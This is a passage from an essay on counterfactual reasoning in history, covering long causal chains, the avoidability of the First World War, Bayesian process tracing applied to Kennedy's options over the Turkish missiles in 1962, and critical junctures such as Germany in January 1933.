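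Lebow adds that a President Nixon would have appointed a different defence secretary, who would have chosen a different chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, and promotions at lower ranks would have changed too. Individual officers' behaviour mattered in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Lebow admits that nobody could finish tracing all such effects, and asks only for the most important ones. Effects on the people and places involved in the outcome are a sensible place to start. The Bay of Pigs qualifies because it involved the same island and the same Cuban leader only eighteen months before the missile crisis.

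### Long chains

Lebow also invented a deliberately far-fetched counterfactual in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and Europe avoids both world wars and the Holocaust. Mozart has to survive and then develop a new style. Other composers, artists and writers have to take it up, romanticism has to lose ground as a result, and this has to change politics by restraining nationalism. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. Lebow notes that the political changes would need several more steps, such as reforms in Austria-Hungary and a Germany content with its position. With eight steps the figure falls to about 0.4%. (Lebow prints .003, but the exact product is 0.0039.)

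| Chance of each step | Three steps | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |

This is the conjunction problem. Every added detail makes a story less probable, although it may also make the story more convincing to read.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of its steps' conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. These can be much higher than the chances of the same steps on their own. If artists all over Europe had already adopted Mozart's new style, a decline of romanticism would no longer be a remote possibility. A chain that starts with a 50% step and continues with four 80% steps has a total chance of about 20%.

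The same arithmetic applies to historians' serious proposals. Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe might have become something like today's European Union. Lebow lists what this would have required. Germany would have had to defeat France and then Russia, run the continent in a way that benefited other nations, gain their acceptance of its dominance, be satisfied with what it had won, and become liberal in its politics. Even at a generous 70% for each of the six steps, the chance of all six is only about 12%.

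A figure this low doesn't show that the real outcome was inevitable. If a history has eight turning points, each with two equally likely results, there are 256 possible histories, and each has a probability of about 0.4%, including the one that happened. The probability of any particular alternative is low because it is described in detail. The actual course of events would have looked just as improbable if described in the same detail beforehand.

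Lebow therefore asks writers to specify whether their antecedent should produce one specific world, a set of worlds with something in common, or any world that differs from the real one in the relevant respect. Avoidability depends on all the worlds without the outcome, so P(a), the chance that an action prevents the outcome, is the combined probability of those worlds if the action is taken. Someone could consistently give British neutrality a 12% chance of producing an early European Union and a 60% chance of preventing the Second World War, since many other histories also lack that war.

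Fearon proposes a proximity criterion to deal with long causal chains. He would assess a counterfactual only where the causal mechanisms are well understood and the distances in time and space are too small for several mechanisms to interact chaotically. Levy reports that Fearon illustrated this with cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules about their neighbours. The patterns are regular over a few steps but irregular over many, even though the rules never change.

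Lebow replies that this would exclude some of the most important uses of counterfactuals. Many theories of international relations concern the type of government a state has or the balance of power between states, and no small change shortly before the outcome can alter those. He also doubts that any antecedent has one intended effect and hardly any others. Levy takes a middle position, allowing longer chains if the analyst admits that the results are much less certain.

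A strict version of the criterion would cause trouble for any study of lasting avoidance. It suits P(a) fairly well if the action comes shortly before the outcome. But L(a), the chance that nothing later causes the outcome anyway, usually covers several years, and the analyst cannot leave it out. Fearon himself accepts, however, that one may be able to show that without *x* the result would not have been *y*, even if one cannot say what it would have been. Levy also observes that some things, such as the general level of the stock market, are easier to predict over the long term than the short term. To estimate L, an analyst needs to know roughly how often dangerous crises arose and how dangerous they were, but not which crisis would have come in which month.

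### Return to course

In February 1965, Viet Cong fighters attacked the barracks of American military advisers at Pleiku in South Vietnam. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy urged President Johnson to respond with sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and people often name the attack as an important cause of American escalation. Bundy's later comment that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly" casts doubt on the attack's importance.

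Another attack of this kind would be a redirecting counterfactual, a later development that brings history back to its original course. Levy points out that the Viet Cong might have attacked again on their own initiative, or the United States might have provoked an attack that it could blame on the enemy. The second possibility is easy to overlook, but anyone who wanted the original outcome still wants it after the analyst removes the trigger, and may look for another.

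Lebow replies, in a chapter of Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), that pretexts do not always come along regularly like streetcars. They may be rare or unsuitable, and the underlying conditions may change while leaders wait for a good one. Some causes may have had no replacement. Goertz and Levy quote John Mueller's list of occasions when Hitler might have died or lost his chance of power, including the gas attack of 1918, the influenza of 1919 and the failed coup of 1923. Mueller believes that the Second World War would most probably never have happened without Hitler.

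These cases differ partly in how often new triggers arise. Suppose the analyst removes one trigger, but the underlying conditions stay the same and a new trigger has a 30% chance of arising each year. The chance of five years without a new trigger is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the yearly chance is 5%, it is about 77%. If any new trigger would be enough to cause the outcome, these are the values of L for the five years, so preventing the original trigger accomplishes very little at the higher rate but a good deal at the lower one.

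Real rates seldom stay constant. The underlying dispute may fade, or the people who want a war may become more impatient. A date after which the danger would have passed can therefore be very useful to the analyst, although such dates also affect how people behave beforehand.

An altered history can return to its original course without a new trigger. In Martin and Parker's account of a successful Armada, a weak successor to Philip II is enough for Spain to lose England again. Lebow adds that even a short occupation might have had large and lasting effects elsewhere. Parker thinks that the Armada's defeat opened North America to colonists from northern Europe and made the founding of the United States possible. If so, a few decades of Spanish rule might have permanently deprived England of its American colonies, even though England recovered. Because an altered history can return to its course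 for one outcome and not for another, the analyst has to run this check on the outcome stated at the start.

### The war of 1914

In his chapter in Goertz and Levy, Lebow argues that the First World War depended on the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. He starts with three largely independent chains of causes. German generals feared that Russia's growing army and railways would soon make the Schlieffen Plan unworkable, because it required Germany to defeat France before Russia was ready. Austria-Hungary felt threatened by Serbia, which had doubled its territory and population in the Balkan Wars. Russian leaders had given way to Austria and Germany in 1909 and resolved not to do so again. Lebow thinks that if Austrian and German attitudes had changed even two years apart, Austria would have been less determined to destroy Serbia, or Germany less willing to encourage it.

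He compares this to a house fire. Somebody has left a candle burning on a windowsill, a draught through a badly sealed window blows the curtain into the flame, the smoke alarm has a dead battery, and the owners are out. Removing any one of these conditions would save the house.

Lebow also argues that hardly any other trigger would have worked. He credits the assassination with six effects, all of them probably necessary:

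- Austrian leaders believed that they had to answer the challenge with force.
- It outraged the Austrian and German emperors.
- It removed Franz Ferdinand, the main opponent of war in Vienna.
- It may have persuaded the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to risk a war.
- It helped Bethmann Hollweg to win over the German socialists, without whom he would not have gone ahead.
- It allowed him and the kaiser to approach war in small steps while blaming others.

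Cotenability, one of the four checks, depends in this case on how the assassination fails. Levy distinguishes several versions, including one in which Princip misses the archduke but kills his wife, Sophie. That version would weaken Lebow's argument, since a grieving Franz Ferdinand might not have urged restraint. The argument works better if the car keeps to its planned route and both of them live. The historian Samuel Williamson has suggested a similar version in which Princip instead kills Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia and a member of the war party. Franz Ferdinand and the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, usually disagreed, but in that version both would have been alive and against war.

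But the archduke's survival would change other things too. He wanted to restructure the empire as soon as he came to the throne, and he disliked the Hungarians. The old emperor died in November 1916, so any version of the story that continues to 1917 has to allow for Franz Ferdinand's accession and probably for a serious quarrel with Hungary.

Almost nothing else has to change for a driver to follow the planned route, so enabling changes are not a problem. The chain is also short if the consequent is only that no general war begins in the summer of 1914. In June the Austrian foreign minister was starting a diplomatic campaign in the Balkans, and according to Lebow nobody was talking of war. Levy's chapter in the same volume supports a high P for that summer. He identifies several conditions without which the war would not have spread, including Germany's support for Austria and its belief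 that Britain would stay neutral at first.

The last check raises a problem. Lebow believes that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced the German army to replace the Schlieffen Plan with a more defensive strategy, which would have made German leaders more cautious in a crisis. Levy finds this quite plausible and thinks German leaders in 1914 would have too, so he expects they would have started a war before it came true. If they had missed the chance in 1914, the generals would have pressed them to find another while Germany could still hope to win.

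Levy makes the same objection to a later opportunity, the proposal during the July crisis that Austria occupy Belgrade and stop there. This might have allowed time for negotiations, but Levy doubts that a settlement on those terms would have survived the next crisis.

Princip apparently agreed with Levy, since Tenembaum, a lecturer in diplomacy at Tel Aviv University, reports that when somebody asked him in prison about the many deaths, he replied that Germany would have found another excuse. This is weak evidence, because Princip knew nothing of German planning and had an obvious reason to believe that the war would have happened without him. Tenembaum also distinguishes between saying that the war would have occurred anyway and saying that it might have. Levy's argument from German incentives is a reason to think a later war more likely, but not certain.

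Levy and Lebow agree that Germany's opportunity was closing but draw opposite conclusions. Some invented figures show how much this matters. If suitable triggers were as rare as Lebow thinks, the risk of war might have been 7% a year, giving an 80% chance of peace for three years. If German leaders had become steadily more determined to find a pretext, the yearly risk might have risen from 20% to 30% and then 45%, reducing that chance to 31%.

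Schroeder's reverse test starts from a continued peace and works back to what it would have required. Goertz and Levy summarise his answer: the rules and norms of great-power foreign policy made the war very hard to avoid, and it would have been almost impossible for leaders to do everything that peace required. They add that he regarded events like the assassination as a product of those policies. On that view, removing one such event would leave the policies that produced it in place.

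Lebow and Schroeder disagree about less than it seems. In *Prudence vs Recklessness* (2025), an extract from his book on the war's origins, Schroeder says that historians largely agree on how the war started and who started it, and that the real debate is about the aims and decisions behind it. He can also accept that the archduke's driver could have taken a different road. Their arguments also share a structure, since Lebow thinks war needed many things to happen together and Schroeder thinks the same about peace.

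Both could be right, because they are talking about different lengths of time. If the risk of a general war was 15% every year, war was unlikely in any particular year, but the chance of a full decade of peace was only about 20%. They do disagree about what would have happened to the yearly risk after a peaceful summer in 1914. Lebow expects that it would have been low and would have fallen further by 1917. Schroeder's argument implies that it would have stayed high until the powers changed how they dealt with one another.

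The reverse test has its own weakness here. A long list of requirements may show that a secure and settled peace was improbable, but Europe could have avoided a general war until 1917 without such a peace, by getting through one crisis after another as it had for years. Levy counts earlier crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13, four in nine years, and none of them led to a general war. For three more years of peace to be less likely than not, the yearly risk of a general war would have to exceed about 21%. If crises had continued at the same rate, nearly half of them would have had to end in a general war.

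This favours Lebow only moderately, because the earlier crises were not independent trials, and some of the peaceful endings made the next crisis worse. Germany and Austria got their way in 1909 by humiliating Russia, which is why Russia would not back down in 1914. According to Levy, Germany also had more reason to fight with each passing year.

Documents from before 28 June 1914 could change Lebow's mind if they showed that Bethmann Hollweg or the kaiser, and not only the generals, meant to find or create a pretext for war within the next few years. Most of the known evidence suggests otherwise. German chancellors refused the army's requests for war in 1905 and 1912, and Lebow argues that the kaiser and chancellor found it extremely hard to accept responsibility for starting one. Evidence that some of his six effects were unnecessary would also count against him, because more events could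 then have served as triggers. He has good support for at least his claim about the socialists. In February 1913 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged his Austrian counterpart to leave Serbia alone. Moltke thought that ordinary Germans would not back a war if Austria had provoked it and the Serbs seemed willing to compromise.

Schroeder's case would suffer most from evidence that a short list of measures, which governments could feasibly have taken, would have kept the peace for years. Signs that the powers could still settle Balkan disputes together without humiliating any of them would also weaken it. Levy would first ask whether the conditions that made Germany's fear of Russia so dangerous in 1914 would probably have lasted, or come back, during the next two or three years. This question is narrower, but it bears on all three positions.

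## Testing with evidence whether the alternative was open

Moltke's advice to his Austrian counterpart in February 1913 supports Lebow's argument about 1914 because Moltke gave it before anyone knew that a war was coming or what would set it off. Process tracing is the use of such evidence to test a causal claim about a single case, one step at a time. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as a search for diagnostic evidence, which helps to tell one hypothesis from another. What counts as diagnostic depends largely on prior knowledge. Moltke's remark about public opinion would mean little to a reader who did not know that Bethmann Hollweg wanted the socialists on his side. Collier also insists on careful description, since an analyst cannot explain how a government's position changed without first establishing what it was on particular dates.

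### What the evidence can reach

Every counterfactual has a branching point, where the altered history leaves the real one. The events before it happened, so an analyst can look for evidence of what the actors considered, ordered, feared and prepared. Levy concludes that after the branching point there are no actual events for process tracing to follow, so the analyst has to rely on theory.

Lebow allows that historians sometimes have limited evidence of how leaders would have acted, because some leaders left traces of what they meant to do in various contingencies. Nobody can observe how Hitler would have responded if Britain and France had shown in the 1930s that they were ready to fight. But Lebow calls the question eminently researchable, since historians can use German documents to estimate when it became too late to deter him.

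Documents are therefore most useful for estimating O(a), the chance that somebody could have taken the step. They help estimate P(a) if they reveal how the other side meant to respond. They are least useful for estimating L(a), which may depend on people and crises that the writers never thought about.

A record of what someone expected can be excellent evidence of that person's beliefs but poor evidence of how others would have acted. Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted Kennedy's resolve, and that a firmer stand at the Bay of Pigs or over Berlin would have prevented the deployment. Evidence that came out under Gorbachev suggested the opposite. According to Lebow, Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop any ships carrying them openly. An analyst with complete records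 from Washington could have described Kennedy's belief correctly and still been wrong about what a firmer stand would have achieved.

### Four tests

The four standard tests for evidence about a single case come from Stephen Van Evera. Bennett and Collier classify them by whether a hypothesis must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. In an invented example, a cabinet rejected a compromise on the eve of a war, and the hypothesis is that it could have accepted.

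- A **straw-in-the-wind test** is neither necessary nor sufficient. If the foreign minister had a reputation for moderation, the hypothesis becomes slightly more plausible.
- A **hoop test** is necessary but not sufficient. The offer must have reached the capital before the cabinet decided. If it arrived a day late, the hypothesis fails, but if it arrived in time, the ministers may still have been determined to refuse.
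- A **smoking-gun test** is sufficient but not necessary. A telegram of acceptance that the cabinet approved and then withdrew an hour later would confirm the hypothesis. Most cabinets that could have accepted would have left no such telegram, so failing to find one means little.
- A **doubly decisive test** is both. A full transcript of the last meeting might serve, because the ministers would turn out to be either close to accepting or firmly against it.

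Collier treats these categories as a rule of thumb. The same piece of evidence may be a straw in the wind in one study and a hoop test in another, depending on what the researcher already knows and how the hypothesis is worded. Mahoney adds that doubt turns hoop tests and smoking-gun tests into straws in the wind. If the telegraph office kept an incomplete log, for example, a missing entry for the offer no longer eliminates the hypothesis.

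### From tests to probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the tests a numerical form:

odds of H₁ against H₂ after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the chance of finding evidence E if hypothesis H is true. In the table below, the likelihoods are invented and belief in the hypothesis always starts at 50%.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
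|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.40 | 70% | 8% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 97% | 5% |

In the hoop test, finding the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which turns even odds into 70%. Not finding it multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, which leaves 8%. In the smoking-gun test, finding the evidence raises the odds a lot, while not finding it lowers them only a little. The arithmetic also illustrates Mahoney's point about doubt. If gaps in the log reduce the first likelihood in the hoop test from 0.95 to 0.70, failing the test lowers belief only to 33%, rather than 8%.

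Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs (2015) replaced the yes-or-no questions behind the four tests with continuous scales, and combined evidence about single cases with statistical data about many. Their model sorts cases into types according to what would have happened with and without the suspected cause. In a "destined" case, the outcome would have happened either way. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, find these types cumbersome for a researcher who only wants the best explanation of one case. But the types suit a study of avoidability well, because whether a war was "destined" is close to what the analyst wants to know.

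Fairfield and Charman would drop the four tests, since evidence supports a hypothesis by degrees and the likelihoods already measure the degree. They express the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The smoking gun in the table weighs only 10 decibels, and Bennett's illustrative one, with likelihoods of 0.20 and 0.05, weighs 6. Fairfield and Charman are right that the names add nothing to the calculation, and "smoking gun" can make fairly modest evidence sound conclusive. But the names are still useful for planning research. For example, someone with a week in the archives who wants to know whether the cabinet could have accepted the offer should start by checking when it arrived.

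Their more important advice is to compare a hypothesis with specific rivals, never with its bare negation. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. "A did not do it" covers both possibilities, so it can't sensibly be given a single likelihood.

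Fairfield studied why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the abolition of a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich in 2005. Fairfield thinks the president forced the opposition to accept by publicly linking the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Government sources said that the governing coalition had considered abolishing the subsidy during several earlier reforms and had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman give this testimony 30 decibels against the rival explanation that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, because the institutions had been the same on the earlier occasions. They give it only 3 decibels, or about 2 to 1, against the rival explanation that the right's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005.

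### Kennedy and the Turkish missiles

On Friday 26 October 1962, Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy and offered, in vague terms, to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. On Saturday he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy sent a reply that accepted the first offer and left Turkey out. He also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to speak privately to the Soviet ambassador about the Jupiters. On Sunday Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

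If Khrushchev had refused on Sunday morning, Kennedy might have accepted a public trade rather than attack Cuba. Documents and recordings can show what Kennedy was considering until then, but what he would have chosen on Monday or Tuesday has to be inferred.

Following Fairfield and Charman's advice, an analyst can set out three hypotheses about Kennedy's first major step after a refusal. He might have accepted a public trade, tightened the naval blockade while putting off both a trade and an attack, or bombed Cuba (counting strikes on its air defences as well as on the missile sites). Here each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. Lebow reports that experts' judgements about this crisis varied with the wording of the question, so a survey of experts would not be a safer starting point.

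The first piece of evidence comes from Lebow's research with Janice Gross Stein. Kennedy thought he had to compel Khrushchev to remove the missiles, because otherwise Khrushchev would doubt his resolve and challenge the West more seriously in Berlin. This suggests that a public trade was not open to him, since it could have looked like weakness. The evidence is only moderate, because Kennedy also feared that an attack on Cuba would lead to the loss of Berlin.

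The richest source is Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings with the ExComm, the committee of advisers he had assembled for the crisis. Bundy and Blight (1987) published an edited transcript of the Saturday meetings in *October 27, 1962*. Bundy, who had taken part in the meetings as national security adviser, transcribed the recordings himself.

On the tapes, Kennedy repeatedly argues for the trade, often against his advisers. He says that the Jupiters are not militarily useful and that Khrushchev's proposal would look like "a very fair trade" to any rational person. If it later came out that he had invaded Cuba after turning down such a deal, he says, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war". According to the History News Network, he had already been exploring the Turkish option for more than a week.

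These remarks are much easier to explain if Kennedy was prepared to trade, but he could have said much the same if he meant to attack. He knew the tape was running and may have had future readers in mind. He also wanted the NATO allies to understand that rejecting a trade might lead to war, so that they could not blame him afterwards.

Kennedy also made the trade conditional on the agreement of the Turks and NATO. Rather than accept it over their opposition, he said, "I'd rather go to the total blockade route", which he called a lesser step than military action. This is one of the most direct statements on the question in the transcript, and it favours the blockade. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey* discusses critics who argue that Khrushchev had offered the trade publicly and that Kennedy refused it at the risk of war.

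It is hard to tell how firm the Turkish opposition was. In Bundy's transcript, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, tells Kennedy that the American ambassador to Turkey calls the idea "absolutely anathema". In the History News Network's version, Nitze attributes this to the Turks themselves. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department specialist, later said that Turkey and the other allies had not valued the missiles much. Even if Garthoff was right, Kennedy had to decide based on what his officials were telling him.

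Other decisions point towards an attack. On Saturday evening Kennedy approved a call-up of 24 air reserve squadrons, which had roughly 300 transport aircraft needed for an invasion. An American U-2 reconnaissance plane had been lost over Cuba that day, and its pilot killed. Kennedy put off retaliating, but he said if the Cubans fired on American aircraft again on Sunday and the Soviet Union gave no satisfactory answer, the United States should destroy all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. McNamara, the defence secretary, expected that an attack on Cuba would have to be all-out and would almost certainly lead to an invasion. But he also recommended the call-up as a signal of what lay ahead, so it could have been meant as pressure. Kennedy also said he was not yet convinced of the case for invading.

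The private assurance about the Jupiter missiles is also mixed evidence. The National Security Archive describes it as a promise to remove them speedily on the basis of a secret understanding. Blight's 1987 commentary describes a weaker statement that the missiles would probably go in due course anyway. On either account, Kennedy was willing to give up the missiles, which makes it less likely that he would have attacked to keep them. But he was also anxious to hide the concession, and a public trade would have exposed it.

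The last item is a letter from Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, to a historians' conference in March 1987. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, for U Thant, the acting secretary-general, to issue. The statement proposed removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. Cordier was to give it to U Thant only after a further signal, which never came. The plan would have made the trade easier for Kennedy, because he could have accepted it from a mediator instead of from Khrushchev.

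Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that a particular source said something. Here the evidence is that Rusk told this story 25 years later, and the analyst has to ask how likely he was to tell it under each hypothesis. Rusk said that only he, Kennedy and Cordier had known of the plan, and the other two were dead. Former advisers at the conference were astonished. Rusk had served Kennedy and might have wanted him to look careful and humane. But someone who was only trying to improve Kennedy's reputation would probably have left out Rusk's qualifications that the plan was one of several options, that Kennedy would not necessarily have used it at once, and that a tighter blockade was also under consideration. Bernstein responded cautiously, beginning "If it was in fact Kennedy's strategy".

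The table applies Bayes' rule to these items in turn. The likelihoods are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. Each likelihood is meant to account for the items above it.

| Evidence | Likelihood if trade / blockade / attack | Trade | Blockade | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Kennedy's belief that he had to show resolve | 0.40 / 0.60 / 0.60 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
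| His arguments for a trade | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0.15 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| His preference for a blockade over defying NATO | 0.15 / 0.40 / 0.15 | 25% | 66% | 9% |
| The call-up and the plan for Monday | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.80 | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| The private assurance about the Jupiters | 0.60 / 0.50 / 0.30 | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Rusk's letter | 0.30 / 0.15 / 0.08 | 43% | 48% | 9% |

An analyst who considered only a trade and an attack would put the odds of a trade at 5 to 1, or 83%. Including the blockade as a third option lowers the chance that a trade would have come first to 43%. But the blockade would probably only have postponed the choice between the other two. If Kennedy was then as likely to trade as to attack, the overall chance that he would have traded rather than attacked is about 67%.

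Blight is more confident. His commentary suggests that Kennedy went to bed on Saturday knowing that he might tighten the blockade or trade the missiles, but that he "would not go to war". This is a plausible reading of Kennedy's wishes, but it is harder to reconcile with Kennedy's plan for Monday, which could have started a war even if he did not want one.

Whether war was avoidable is an easier question, because it requires only that Kennedy *could* have made the trade. He had argued for it all day, he had the authority to order it, and according to Rusk he had arranged a way to do it. O(a) for a public trade is therefore high, even if he would have tried the blockade first. P(a) is less certain. Khrushchev had publicly asked for this exchange, so refusing would have been awkward. But Llewellyn Thompson, Kennedy's adviser on Soviet affairs, expected him to demand more, with the Americans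 matching every aircraft and technician withdrawn from Cuba as well as every missile. The American recordings can prove that Thompson feared this, but they can't prove that Khrushchev would have done it.

### How the method goes wrong

Researchers may conclude that an option was unavailable because they find no record of it. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters about the crisis, and the Unredacted blog post *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) points out that none of them mentions the secret deal over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. A historian with only the letters could easily conclude that Kennedy offered nothing on Turkey.

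The size of this mistake depends on how likely a record was. Suppose a historian is 50% confident that two leaders had a deal. If they would have mentioned a deal in their letters 80% of the time, finding no mention lowers that confidence to 17%. If they wanted to keep it secret and would have mentioned it only 10% of the time, confidence falls only to 47%.

Some records may never have existed. Lebow and Stein spent several years on a book about Cold War crises, searching archives in four countries and interviewing former American, Soviet, Israeli and Egyptian policymakers. They still found no hard evidence about the motives for some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Neither leader shared all his reasoning even with his closest advisers, and Khrushchev told different officials what he thought they wanted to hear. Lebow and Stein suspect that Khrushchev himself never worked out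 which of his several goals in Cuba mattered most, in which case no document could identify his main motive.

Memoirists often have something to justify, and even honest ones saw only part of what happened. In the Digital Library of Georgia's *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas Schoenbaum ca. 1985* (1985), Rusk remarks that the sixteen members of the ExComm would have written sixteen rather different accounts. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* gives the impression that news of the lost U-2 came before the president approved the reply to Khrushchev's first letter. Blight found from the recordings that the approval came considerably earlier. The order matters because the memoir's version makes the reply look like a reaction to the shock of the pilot's death. Blight also noticed that participants who later recalled their gloom that night did not mention that a trade was still available.

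More basically, analysts can choose likelihoods to suit their conclusions. Before Rusk's letter is taken into account, the odds of a trade against an attack in the table are 4 to 3, or a 57% chance of a trade. A sceptic who thinks Rusk would have told his story whatever Kennedy had intended can use a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the chance at 57%. The table's ratio of 3.75 raises it to 83%, and an admirer of Kennedy who chose 15 would get 95%. The letter itself does not show which ratio is correct.

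Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that social science has no clear procedure for turning this kind of evidence into numbers, and that putting numbers on vague judgements can make them look precise. They think giving a range instead of a single figure only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. They also found the method laborious. Their full analysis of the one Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases, and students could not learn to use the method successfully in a day or two of intensive workshops.

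Bennett (2022) recalls in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, that Humphreys answered such doubts by saying the Bayesian form only makes visible, and more reliable, the judgements researchers had to make anyway. That seems to be its main benefit. The sceptic and the admirer can now see that they disagree about Rusk's motives, though they may agree about every other row. Analysts can guard against their own preferences by repeating the calculation with different likelihoods, or by fixing the likelihoods before they look at the evidence.

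Finally, an analyst can easily count the same evidence twice. Fairfield and Charman require each likelihood to take account of all the evidence already used. If an informant repeats a story that appeared in a newspaper seven months earlier, the informant may have read the newspaper. Kennedy's remarks in favour of a trade raise the same problem, because he made them within a few hours, to the same people and for much the same reasons. Together, they have a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for a trade against an attack, which turns even odds into an 80% probability of a trade. An analyst who treated three of them as independent and gave each the same ratio would get 64 to 1, or 98%.

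Rusk's disclosure also exists in several versions, all of which come from Rusk: his letter, a report in the *New York Times*, his confirmation to the *Los Angeles Times*, and an account of the conference by George Ball, who had been his deputy. Ball called himself Rusk's "alter ego", but nobody had told him about the plan in 1962, so he can confirm only what was in the letter.

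## Dating the moment when the alternatives closed

In 1914, officials could have ended the archduke's visit at any point before Princip shot him. By the first days of August, probably no government could have kept the peace. Sometime in the five weeks between, the alternatives to a general war closed. The closing date is the last day on which the war could still have been avoided.

An analyst could look for the date when the alternatives closed by repeating the whole procedure for every day of the crisis, but each day needs its own antecedent, chain of consequences and evidence. Political scientists who study institutions narrow the search by looking for a short period in which choices mattered more than usual, or for one surprising event that made the outcome likely. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock instead asked experts to estimate how likely the outcome was on each date. The estimates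 changed with the wording of the question, which is a reason to be cautious about dating turning points by judgement.

### Critical junctures

Institutions often change little for decades and then a great deal within months. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much likelier to affect the outcome under study than in the periods before and after. The juncture is short relative to the process it sets off, so a decade may count as one for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the following year. Once the juncture ends, the choices already made constrain later ones, so its end is a natural first guess at the date when the alternatives closed.

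Their best example is Germany in January 1933, in the weeks before Hitler became chancellor. They rely on the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who reconstructed the decisions of about a dozen men in the German political establishment. Turner concluded from documents, many of them previously unavailable, that these men had been free to choose and that powerful interests behind the scenes had not dictated their decisions. He also argued that a different choice would have mattered, because the army could have kept order and pushed the Nazis to the margins, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling.

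Turner thought that a return to full democracy was already out of reach by that January, but that a military regime was still possible. On his account, the end of German democracy was unavoidable before the month began, while a Nazi dictatorship could still be avoided, so the date when the alternatives closed depends on the outcome being studied. Capoccia and Kelemen argue more generally that a juncture is critical only for a particular institution, and that a crisis that transforms a country's parties may leave its courts or trade unions unchanged. The claim that "Germany's fate was sealed" by some date therefore cannot be tested until the analyst specifies which outcome had become unavoidable.

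To compare rival candidates, they propose a score for how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The first part of the formula, the probability jump, is larger when the probability rose a lot and ended close to 1. The second part, the temporal leverage, is larger when a brief juncture had a long-lasting effect. The logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highest just because they are old.

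In one example, a decision taken years before an outcome raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and another taken hours before raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. The jump terms are about 0.33 and 0.05. That ranking also makes sense for a study of avoidability, since the first decision made the outcome more likely than not, while the second removed only a small chance that anyone could still have used to avoid it.

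P₀ is the lowest point rather than the starting point because some junctures end where they began. Suppose a democracy's chance of surviving falls from 90% to 40% during a crisis, then recovers to 90%. Comparing before and after shows no change, although for a few weeks the regime was more likely to fall than to last. Capoccia and Kelemen insist on counting such near misses. A historian who studies only the democracies that collapsed cannot tell how late in a crisis others were still able to recover. Capoccia's work on Europe between the wars includes both kinds, so a choice that is hypothetical for one country can be one that another country actually made. The comparison is weaker when the crises came at different times, because politicians in the later ones had watched the earlier ones and may have acted differently as a result.

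The time term causes more trouble. Capoccia and Kelemen describe it as the duration of the juncture's impact, and for Germany they compare one month with the twelve years the regime lasted. But in the formula, T₁ covers only the time up to the outcome. If the outcome is a consolidated dictatorship, one could date it to August 1934, when Hitler took over the powers of the presidency, eighteen months after his appointment as chancellor. With invented probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, using twelve years gives a score of about 2.4, and using eighteen months gives about 1.4.

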